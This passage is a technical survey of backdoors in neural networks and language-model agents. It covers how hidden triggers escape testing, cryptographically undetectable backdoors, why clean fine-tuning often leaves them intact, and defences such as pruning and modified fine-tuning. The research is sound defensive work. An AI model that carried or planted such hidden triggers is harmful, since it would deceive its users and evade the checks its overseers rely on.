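A tester may not need the exact trigger, though. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a five-token trigger appeared. They then tested 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens at each length from zero to five. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters responded often to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to incomplete triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. If one token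 is enough, a tester can try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary in 50 seconds. However, the study used fixed triggers, and a backdoor need not respond to an inexact trigger.

The count also assumes that every string is equally likely to be the trigger, but some triggers are ordinary words that can turn up in a test by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, false activations were most common with one-word triggers, at about 1% of queries, and least common with triggers of four or five words, at about 0.1%. At 1%, a tester has a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor within about 300 random queries, and at 0.1% within about 3,000. Finding the backdoor this way is feasible if the tester can recognise the leak.

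A trigger can also be a general property of the input. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used agents triggered by a city named in the system prompt, such as Reykjavik, by a range of network addresses, by a formal style, or by requests in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. No test set of English requests, however large, would contain any of those four languages. But a tester who thought of varying the language would need only a few dozen requests, and the result would be obvious because the agents printed a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before they acted.

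How much a clever search helps depends on what the tester can learn from failed guesses. If incomplete triggers sometimes work, the tester can build on partial successes. Srivastava analyses the opposite extreme, in which the triggered inputs are chosen at random and earlier answers give no clue to where the next one is. If each input has probability ε of being chosen, m queries find a triggered input with probability at most mε, even if the tester uses all the previous answers to choose each query. When ε is one in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding a triggered input, the same limit as for random testing.

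In that construction, triggered inputs are on average just as rare in use as in testing, so the backdoor does little harm. A backdoor is a serious threat only if the attacker can produce triggered inputs at will while the tester can't find any. Cryptography can give the attacker this advantage.

### A backdoor that querying cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants. The researchers ask whether the bank could discover the backdoor by submitting applications of its own choice.

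They define a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to make a small change to an input so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. In mathematical terms, let A be any testing algorithm that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Then

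| Pr(A outputs 1 on the honest model) − Pr(A outputs 1 on the backdoored model) |

must be negligible. This means that as the security parameter n grows, the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c. In practice n is something like the length of the key. Measuring accuracy on a held-out set and comparing it with a threshold is one such algorithm, so a backdoored model of this kind passes that check almost exactly as often as an honest one. The definition also covers testers who choose their queries adaptively, which a fixed test set doesn't allow.

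The paper illustrates the idea with a checksum, a simple calculation on the input that runs alongside the original network. It divides the input's numbers into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match a secret pattern, the checksum overrides the network's answer. Otherwise the original answer stands.

With three groups there are eight possible patterns, so a given input matches a randomly chosen one with probability 1/8. With n groups the probability is 2^−n. Because the secret pattern is chosen at random, this holds for any input that a tester picks without knowing the pattern, however unusual the input is. For n = 40, the probability is about one in 1.1 trillion, and a tester who tried a billion inputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a match. An input that matches 39 of the 40 groups still gets the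 ordinary answer. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing at most one number in each group.

Anyone who examines the network's structure can see the checksum, and anyone who sees enough triggered inputs can work out the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues solve the second problem by replacing the checksum with a digital signature, which requires one key to create and another to verify. The network contains only the verification key, so a tester who has all the weights can check signatures but can't feasibly produce an input that sets off the backdoor. The tester may still notice the signature check, but the paper also has constructions for two particular kinds of network in which inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor.

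The signature result assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they do exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is black-box undetectable.

The signature construction's undetectability may not extend to every backdoor, because there the attacker adds the verification step to the network directly. Most of the backdoors described so far came from training on poisoned examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that this method can't provide the same protection if the secret rule affects training only through the labels. If training on labelled examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. Poisoned labels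 therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

An experiment in the same paper compares two secret rules for sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number is multiplied by a secret weight, and the sequence is a trigger if the sum of the results leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The experiment fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each rule, using 10,000 triggered sequences. On new sequences, half of them triggers, the models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the hard one with 50% to 51%, no better than chance. They reached 82% to 87% accuracy on the training sequences for the hard rule because they had partly memorised them, but they had not learned the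 rule. A defender who trained separate models on the same number of labelled examples recovered the easy rule about as well as the attacker had installed it, but failed to recover the hard one.

The defender in this proof has labelled examples of the trigger, which a user with a clean test set does not have. Khilar also points out that the proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Those proofs don't cover a backdoor learned from poisoned examples, which may also respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger. Such a backdoor still passes a clean test because the test set contains no input that activates it.

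### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Training without an attacker can also produce rules that a test set fails to expose. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance.

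At least three rules fit the original pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues call rules such as the position rule shortcuts, and warn that larger datasets usually still allow them.

They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and relied on pneumonia being more common at some hospitals than at others.

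Suppose a dataset has 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats severe cases, and 800 of its scans show pneumonia, compared with 50 at hospital B. A rule that labels a scan "pneumonia" if it shows A's token and "healthy" otherwise is right on 800 scans from A and 950 from B, or 87.5% of the total, without using any information about the lungs. It will score about the same on more scans from these two hospitals. At a third hospital, where 300 of 1,000 scans show pneumonia and none has A's token, the rule is right 70% of the time but misses all 300 pneumonia cases.

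The token inflates the score because it is present in the test data, while the sticker rule doesn't raise the clean score because the sticker is absent. Both rules go unnoticed because the test data contain no example where the rule the model learned and the one the developer wanted give different answers.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They tested pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records by changing details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The resulting models had similar held-out scores but behaved differently on tests for particular weaknesses. This makes strange behaviour on unusual inputs harder to interpret as a sign of a backdoor, because two models trained without one may also differ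 there.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that can reveal such differences. A tester can compute the score separately for each subgroup, use data from a different source, or change one feature of an input and see whether the answer changes. Any of these could expose the pneumonia rule. Separate scores for each hospital would show that it gives every patient at A one answer and every patient at B the other. Its accuracy drops on scans from a third hospital, and its answer changes when the token is covered. To run the last kind of test on the sign classifier, a tester would have to think of adding the sticker.

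A test set can also lack a cue that a model learned without an attacker planting it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink raises the score on a test set with the same marks but has no effect on a test set of unmarked photographs. The tester can't tell from the score on unmarked photographs that an ink mark around a harmless mole might produce a diagnosis of cancer, just as they couldn't detect a planted trigger that was absent from the test set. The ink is likely to appear sooner than a planted trigger, because surgeons in other clinics also mark lesions, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that almost nobody would produce by accident.

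## Why do gradients from clean data leave the hidden path almost unchanged?

A clean test misses the sticker rule because no test image activates it. Clean fine-tuning often leaves the rule in place for a similar reason. It updates each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss on clean images, and a small change to a weight in the hidden path often has no effect.

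### The gradient of one weight

Suppose a weight w carries the activation a of one neuron into the sum z that a neuron in the next layer computes. If w grows by 0.001, z grows by 0.001 × a. Let δ, the error signal, be the rate at which the loss rises as z grows. The loss then changes by about 0.001 × a × δ, so

gradient of w = δ × a

A bias acts like a weight on an input that is always 1, so its gradient is simply δ.

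Training programs compute error signals from the output backwards. Consider a classifier with two possible answers, 1 and 0. Its final sum s, the logit, determines the probability of answer 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the correct answer is 1, the loss is −ln p, and the error signal at the logit works out as p − 1. For a neuron further back,

δ = slope × sum of (outgoing weight × error signal at the neuron it leads to)

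The slope here is the slope of the neuron's activation function. For ReLU, it is 1 when the neuron's sum is positive and 0 when it is negative.

If a ReLU neuron is dormant on an example because its input sum is negative, the weights on both sides of it get no gradient from that example. Its outgoing weights get none because its activation is zero, and its bias and incoming weights get none because its slope is zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a study of such neurons, notes that this makes it difficult for them to recover. The update for a batch adds up the gradients of all its examples, so these weights stay exactly the same only if the neuron is dormant on every clean example.

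Gradients also become small, even in active neurons, when the model is already confident in the right answer. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the error signal at that class's logit is −0.1, and at 0.9999 it is −0.0001. Fine-tuning the sign classifier on more American signs therefore makes only small updates throughout the network, because the classifier already gets most of them right. Swedish signs would cause larger errors and updates at first, but a neuron that is also dormant on Swedish signs would still get no update.

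### A worked example

Let x = 1 be an ordinary feature of an image, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. A small network has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(4t − 2)

logit = 2h₁ − 10h₂

The correct answer is 1, with or without the trigger. On the clean input, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is ReLU(−2) = 0, so the logit is 2 and the probability of the correct answer is 0.881. With the trigger, h₂ is 2 and the logit is 2 − 20 = −18, so the network almost certainly outputs 0.

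The error signal at the logit is 0.881 − 1 = −0.119 on the clean input and almost exactly −1 on the triggered input if it is labeled correctly. The table shows the resulting gradients.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on the clean input | Gradient on the triggered input with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight of h₁ | 2 | −0.119 | −1 |
| Output weight of h₂ | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Weight of h₂ on t | 4 | 0 | 10 |
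| Bias of h₂ | −2 | 0 | 10 |

Training on one example that contains the trigger and has the correct label would repair this network. With a step size of 1, a single update changes h₂'s weight on t from 4 to −6 and its bias from −2 to −12, so h₂ stays at zero even when the trigger is present. A user with only clean data has no such example, and updates on clean data leave all three of h₂'s weights unchanged.

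Clean training could still cancel the trigger indirectly, by making h₁'s contribution large enough to outweigh it. Suppose training changes only h₁'s output weight, w. This weight has to rise from 2 to 20 to bring the triggered logit up to zero. At step size 1, each update adds 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^w), which shrinks quickly as w grows. The number of steps needed to get from 2 to w is about

(e^w + w) − (e² + 2)

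That is 144 steps to reach 5, about 22,000 to reach 10, and about e^20, or 485 million, to reach 20. If h₁'s input weight and bias also train, its activation grows along with w, and the total drops to about 9 million steps. The clean loss falls throughout, as a user would expect.

### Tokens that the clean data never contain

In a language model's input embedding, absent tokens get no gradient even without a dormant neuron. This layer is a table with one row of numbers per token, where the model looks up each token of its input. The lookup is equivalent to giving each row an activation of 1 if its token is present and 0 if it isn't, so the row of a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data has a gradient of exactly zero. Only weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights, can change such a row (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*).

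The last layer also has a table, the output embedding, with one row for each token the model could produce next. To predict the next token, the model computes a score for each row and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If h is the list of activations entering this layer and p is the probability the model gives to an incorrect token, the gradient of that token's row is p × h. A token that never occurs in the data is always incorrect, so every position in the text lowers its score slightly.

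Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured this difference after further training on new text, mainly Korean. In five models with separate input and output tables, between 35% and 51% of the numbers in the input table had never received a gradient, while every number in the output table had.

Some models use one table for both reading and writing tokens. In these models, a token absent from the data still gets gradients from the output side, and *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that output gradients dominate the shared table early in training. If the trigger is a rare token, clean fine-tuning can therefore change its row. These changes make the model less likely to write the token, but they may or may not weaken the model's response to reading it.

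A zero-gradient row explains less when the trigger consists of common tokens. The individual tokens of Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", may well appear in clean text, and their rows would then change. Only the whole phrase is absent, so the weights most likely to escape updates from clean data are those of later-layer neurons that respond to that phrase.

### Gradient overlap

In most real networks, clean updates reach some part of the hidden path. Whether they weaken the backdoor depends on their direction. The backdoor loss is the training loss on triggered inputs with the target behaviour as the answer, so a low backdoor loss means that the backdoor works. If all the weights change slightly, the backdoor loss changes by about the sum of each weight's change times its entry in the backdoor-loss gradient. A clean update changes each weight by minus the step size times its entry in the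 clean gradient. Therefore

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − step size × gradient overlap

The gradient overlap is the inner product of the two gradients, computed by multiplying their entries for each weight and adding up the results. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study backdoors in coding agents.

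Suppose a network has two weights and its clean gradient is (0.3, 0.1). If the backdoor-loss gradient is (−0.2, −0.5), the overlap is −0.06 − 0.05 = −0.11. A clean update with step size 0.1 then raises the backdoor loss by about 0.011, which weakens the backdoor. If the backdoor-loss gradient is (0.2, 0.5), the overlap is +0.11, and the same update strengthens the backdoor. If it is (0.1, −0.3), the contributions from the two weights cancel and the overlap is zero. The overlap is also zero if every weight has a zero entry in at least one of the two gradients.

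In the worked example, h₂'s weights contribute nothing to the overlap because their clean gradients are zero. The backdoor-loss gradient of h₁'s output weight is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, because the backdoor already works almost perfectly and its loss is close to zero. Multiplying this by the weight's clean gradient, −0.119, gives −1.8 × 10⁻⁹. The negative sign means that clean training weakens the backdoor, but negligibly slowly.

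Measurements of real models have differed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied 14 attacks and 12 defences in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) credits that work with identifying orthogonal gradients, meaning zero overlap between the ordinary and backdoor tasks, as a key characteristic of backdoors. But Zhan and colleagues measured negative overlap in three coding models with ordinary backdoors, and clean fine-tuning eroded all three backdoors.

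Negative overlap can arise when clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. Change the worked example to

h₂ = ReLU(2t + 0.2)

logit = 4h₁ − 10h₂

The logits are still 2 on the clean input and −18 on the triggered one, but h₂ now has an activation of 0.2 and a slope of 1 on the clean input. Its error signal is −0.119 × −10 = 1.19, so one clean update with step size 1 lowers its bias from 0.2 to −0.99. This reduces its activation on the triggered input from 2.2 to 1.01, so it subtracts about 10 from the logit instead of 22. But the update also makes h₂ dormant on the clean input, so further clean updates won't change it.

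The formula is accurate only for small steps. In this example, it predicts that updating h₂'s weights alone will raise the backdoor loss from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the loss actually rises to 0.0023, more than 10,000 times the predicted value. Zhan and colleagues also warn that the gradients change over a fine-tuning run, so an overlap measured at the start doesn't determine the outcome.

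### Weight decay, Adam and smooth activations

The argument so far assumes plain gradient descent and ReLU neurons. Many developers also use weight decay, which in its decoupled form multiplies every weight at every step by

1 − learning rate × decay

regardless of the gradient. (The learning rate is another name for the step size.) With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.01, the factor is 0.999999, so 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by about 1%. In the original worked example, the trigger would then subtract 19.6 from the logit instead of 20. If the clean data kept h₁'s contribution at 2, h₂'s weights would have to shrink to 32% of their size before the trigger stopped changing the answer, which would take about 1.15 million steps.

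Weight decay shrinks unused weights a lot over a full pretraining run. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE, an open language model trained with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1. They found 251 input-embedding rows close to zero, none of which belonged to a token in their sample of the training text. All but one had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², as the formula predicts, while rows for tokens in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. At the peak learning rate, an unused weight would lose about a third of its size in 10,000 steps. But some developers, including those of OLMo 2, exempt embeddings from decay, so unused rows don't shrink at all.

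Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, is a more serious challenge to the argument. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

−learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is usually 10⁻⁸. If a weight has the same gradient g at every step, m is g and √v is the size of g, so the two nearly cancel. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ then moves the weight by 99% of the learning rate, almost as much as a gradient of 1 would. A gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves it by 1%, and a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move it at all.

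In the worked example, Adam still leaves h₂ unchanged but speeds up the change in h₁. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, h₁'s output weight reaches 20 in roughly 250,000 steps rather than 485 million. That is still slow, since 10,000 steps take the weight only from 2 to about 3. But in a real network, millions of weights can each move this far, and their effects can add up.

Han and colleagues showed that such updates matter. Further training made their models worse at predicting the kinds of text they had learned earlier. Freezing the numbers in the output table that had the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of this forgetting in five of the six models, and the models learned the new text just as well. Training can therefore damage behaviour that its data never exercise, and it might damage a backdoor too. However, the study didn't include backdoors, and the damage was in output rows, which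 always receive gradients.

The form of weight decay also matters with Adam. Some training programs add a penalty on large weights to the loss instead of shrinking the weights directly, which is called decoupled decay. The penalty gives an unused weight a small but steady gradient, and Adam scales it up. With the same learning rate and decay as before, a weight of 0.05 would lose most of its size in about 1,000 steps, while decoupled decay would shrink it by 0.1% in the same time.

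The activation function also affects whether clean data produces a gradient. LLaMA uses SiLU and Falcon uses GELU, and *ReLU² Wins* (2024) points out that neither function is exactly zero for negative inputs. SiLU multiplies the sum z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so at z = −2 its value is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. If h₂ in the original example used SiLU, all its weights except the one on t would get a non-zero gradient from clean inputs.

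A non-zero gradient from clean data can strengthen the backdoor. In the SiLU version, h₂'s small negative activation times its output weight of −10 adds 2.4 to the clean logit, which favors the correct answer. One clean update with step size 1 increases this contribution by moving the output weight from −10 to −10.003 and the bias from −2 to −1.989. Both changes also make the trigger slightly more effective, so this is a case of positive overlap.

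Even a ReLU neuron may not stay dormant, because clean updates to earlier layers change its inputs and can switch it back on. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) looked at neurons that stayed at zero over a batch of 8,192 tokens. Very early in training, these neurons could become active again, but somewhat later, further training generally left them unused. The study did not cover fine-tuning on a different kind of data, which might change a neuron's inputs more.

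Dormant neurons are not enough to identify a backdoor. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Those neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection, or to nothing.

### Fine-tuning and pruning in practice

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) first stated the dormant-neuron explanation, that clean fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons unchanged, and tested it on three backdoored networks. A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify anyone as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a spoken-digit network answer with the next digit up, and a sticky note made a road-sign network give a random wrong answer.

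The table gives attack success rates as percentages. For road signs, the rate is the share of clean accuracy that the trigger removes. The starting rates in the pruning experiments differed by about a point for faces and signs.

| | Before | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 43.5 | 13 | 2 |
| Road signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 35 | 28.8 |

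Fine-tuning alone removed one backdoor, weakened another and barely affected the third. These differences did not show in clean accuracy, which stayed at 97.8% for faces and 99.0% for speech, and rose from 84.9% to 85.7% for road signs.

If the dormant-neuron explanation were complete, all three backdoors should have survived largely intact, as the road-sign backdoor did. The face result is especially hard to reconcile with that explanation because the researchers' activation plots showed that some neurons in that network's last convolutional layer clearly responded to the sunglasses but hardly at all to clean faces.

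Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. The plots showed averages, so those neurons could still have been active on a few clean faces. The hidden path also includes weights in other layers that ordinary faces do use, and changing these weights can alter what reaches the dormant neurons or how much their output matters. *Fine-Pruning* doesn't test these possibilities. But the face result does show that we can't conclude a backdoor will survive just because its weights get almost no gradient.

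Pruning targets the dormant neurons directly. The user runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops too far. Liu and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer and stopped once clean accuracy fell by more than 4%. The attack success rate dropped sharply after they removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Fine-tuning the pruned network recovered most or all of the lost accuracy and weakened the remaining backdoors further.

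Pruning works only if the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. It failed in tests on networks where clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. In the face network, the attack success rate dropped only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

If gradients from clean data change shared neurons, fine-tuning should work better on these networks. For road signs, it cut attack success by 48 points, from 89.9% to 41.9%, compared with only 7 points in the original network. For speech, it worked slightly worse than before, cutting attack success from 78% to 52%. It again removed the face backdoor completely.

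Clean and backdoor behavior can also come to share neurons without any special effort by an attacker. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning* (2024) describes hybrid filters, whose removal raises both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. When neurons were pruned until clean accuracy fell by 4 points, the attack success rate stayed the same in some cases and fell by at most 28 points in the others, with large variation between runs. The paper attributes this to the networks having learned the trigger in neurons that clean inputs also use.

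A later experiment with more types of trigger is harder to explain by dormant neurons. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that standard fine-tuning does not effectively remove a backdoor because clean data don't activate it. They fine-tuned five backdoored image classifiers for 25 passes through a small clean dataset. The attack success rate fell only from 99% to 88% for a backdoor triggered by a small patch, and stayed at almost 100% for one triggered by a faint overlaid image. For the other three, which used warped images, triggers tailored to each image, and reduced colour detail, it fell from at least 98% to below 5%, although the fine-tuning data contained none of their triggers either.

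Xu and colleagues also measured how easily they could separate backdoor features from ordinary ones near the end of each network. The three backdoors that fine-tuning removed were the easiest to separate, so a backdoor that is easy to tell apart from the ordinary task isn't necessarily safe from clean updates. This doesn't refute the gradient argument, because separate features don't necessarily mean dormant neurons. If they did, those three backdoors should have been the most likely to survive.

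### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Liu and colleagues noted that fine-tuning starts from weights someone else chose, and they could not rule out weights from which clean training would leave the backdoor in place. Goldwasser and colleagues prove an extreme version of this (Theorem 5.7) for networks of threshold neurons, where each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain value and 0 otherwise. For every such network, there is another of similar size that gives the same output on every input and has zero gradient for every loss function. If the original network has a backdoor, the second one has it too, and gradient descent will never change the second network.

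The proof puts three copies of the original network side by side and adds a final neuron that outputs the majority answer. This neuron sums the copies' outputs, each with a weight of 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's answer, and the other two still determine the majority. A small change to one of the final neuron's weights or to its threshold also leaves the output unchanged, because the three copies always agree and the total is either 0 or 3, well away from 1.5. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, since each one measures the effect of changing a single weight.

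This holds for all inputs, so gradient descent would not repair the network even with correctly labelled triggered examples. But the network can't learn anything else either, so a user who tried to adapt it to Swedish signs would see that the loss never fell. They would know that something was wrong, but not the cause.

Networks trained in practice differ because their neurons don't jump between 0 and 1. With ReLU or SiLU, a small change in a weight usually changes the output of its copy slightly, which changes the sum of the three outputs. If the final neuron passes that change on instead of rounding it away, the gradient is no longer zero. Developers need such neurons to train a network by gradient descent.

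Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a less extreme case that a user would find harder to notice. In their signature-based backdoor, part of the network checks for a digital signature and gives a negative result on every input without a valid one. If that part ends in a ReLU or threshold neuron, its output on those inputs is always zero, and the gradients of all the weights inside it vanish. The rest of the network can still learn from clean data, so the user would see the loss fall as in any other fine-tuning run.

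## When does clean fine-tuning remove a backdoor from an image model?

In the *Fine-Pruning* and *BAN* experiments, fine-tuning removed some backdoors and barely affected others. From 2022 onwards, one group concluded from results like these that fine-tuning is all a defender needs, another concluded that it fails when the attacker poisons little data, and several changed the training objective to make removal more reliable. Most of these groups used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 pixels square, and BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and backdoored models.

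### The case for fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested fine-tuning in three situations. In each, the user had clean images and updated every weight. Ten percent of the original training data was poisoned.

Some users download an encoder, a network that turns images into features, and train a classifier on top of it. With one backdoored encoder, the attack success rate was 99.8% when the user froze the encoder and trained only the classifier. When the user trained the encoder too, the rate fell to 12.7% after one epoch (one pass through the training images), compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. Freezing can therefore preserve a backdoor, and Gu and colleagues froze the convolutional layers in their Swedish-sign experiment.

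Other users adapt a classifier to a new task. Sha and colleagues took backdoored CIFAR-100 classifiers, replaced the last layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. The success rate of a patch trigger fell from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs.

Fine-tuning was least effective at removing backdoors for users who kept the original task. For this case, the researchers fine-tuned on a clean version of the entire training set at the original learning rate of 0.001. After 100 epochs, a backdoor triggered by a faint overlaid image still worked on 97.8% of triggered images.

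Their remedy, super-fine-tuning, changes only the learning rate. The rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back, and after ten epochs the peak drops to 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low rates to preserve its clean accuracy. With this schedule, the overlay backdoor's success rate fell to about 8%, and clean accuracy was 93.7%. For a user who keeps the original task, the claim in the paper's title holds for this schedule but not for ordinary fine-tuning. The test also used the whole training set, which someone who downloads only a checkpoint may not have.

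### Low poisoning rates

An attacker may control far less than 10% of the data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the poisoning rate from 20% down to 0.5%. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03.

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, fine-tuning was effective against patch triggers, overlay triggers and triggers tailored to each image. Against a clean-label backdoor, it was already effective at 5%. Training only the last layer, at much higher learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, worked even better, bringing every attack success rate below 5% while lowering clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower poisoning rates, both methods mostly failed. The table gives attack success rates in percent at a poisoning rate of 1%.

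| Trigger | Before | Last layer trained | Whole network trained | Last layer reset and frozen, rest trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 3.2 |
| Overlay | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 8.5 |
| Tailored to each image | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 5.6 |
| Clean-label | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 65.0 |

Min and colleagues attribute the failures to the network's features, the activations that enter the last layer. They plotted the features of the overlay-backdoored networks in two dimensions. The triggered images formed their own cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%, but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%.

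If a triggered image produces exactly the same features as a clean image of the target class, the last layer has to give both the same answer, so retraining that layer can't help. It is less obvious why fine-tuning should remove the backdoor when the features differ. Suppose clean images of the target class produce the features (3, 0) and triggered images produce (0, 3). The last layer could give the second feature no weight, but clean training will move it toward doing so only if some clean images also activate that feature a little.

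To test whether changing the features helps, the researchers replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained everything before it. The last column of the table shows the results. Over the four triggers and two poisoning rates (1% and 0.5%), the average attack success rate was 15.1%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. This supports their explanation, but the reset also erases the learned link between features and target label, which might weaken a backdoor whatever its features look like. The *BAN* results are also consistent with the explanation, since fine-tuning removed the three backdoors whose features were easiest to separate from clean ones.

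The poisoning rate can't explain everything, though, because the overlay backdoor that lasted 100 epochs in the experiments by Sha and colleagues also had a poisoning rate of 10%.

### Similar settings, different results

Results can vary a lot even when the main settings match. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) and *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) both used BackdoorBench, CIFAR-10, a close variant of ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 10%, and a clean set of 5% of the training images. The table gives attack success rates in percent after ordinary fine-tuning for the seven backdoors that both papers tested. Before fine-tuning, every rate was about 90% or higher.

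| Trigger (name of the attack) | Zhu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 1.3 | 17.1 |
| Pattern generated for each image (Input-aware) | 65.9 | 1.7 |
| Overlaid image (Blended) | 82.2 | 96.1 |
| Faint change tailored to each image (SSBA) | 90.0 | 74.8 |
| Low-frequency pattern (LF) | 93.9 | 78.4 |

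In both papers, fine-tuning removes the patch and stripe backdoors and leaves the last three in the table largely working. Their results for the Input-aware backdoor differ by 64 points. The overall averages don't show this difference because they are nearly equal, at 38.8% over ten backdoors and 38.9% over seven.

Results for the overlay backdoor also disagree. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 1% of the training data for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The attack success rate was still 88.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.1%. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) reports the same network, learning rate and number of epochs, and about the same amount of data. In that paper, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.6%. The larger loss of accuracy suggests that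 fine-tuning changed the network much more in these runs, though the listed settings don't explain why.

Karim and colleagues also trained only the last layer, and all four backdoors they tested this way still worked at least 93% of the time. Min and colleagues had removed backdoors this way at high poisoning rates. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Karim and colleagues used 0.01 and Min and colleagues used at least 0.3.

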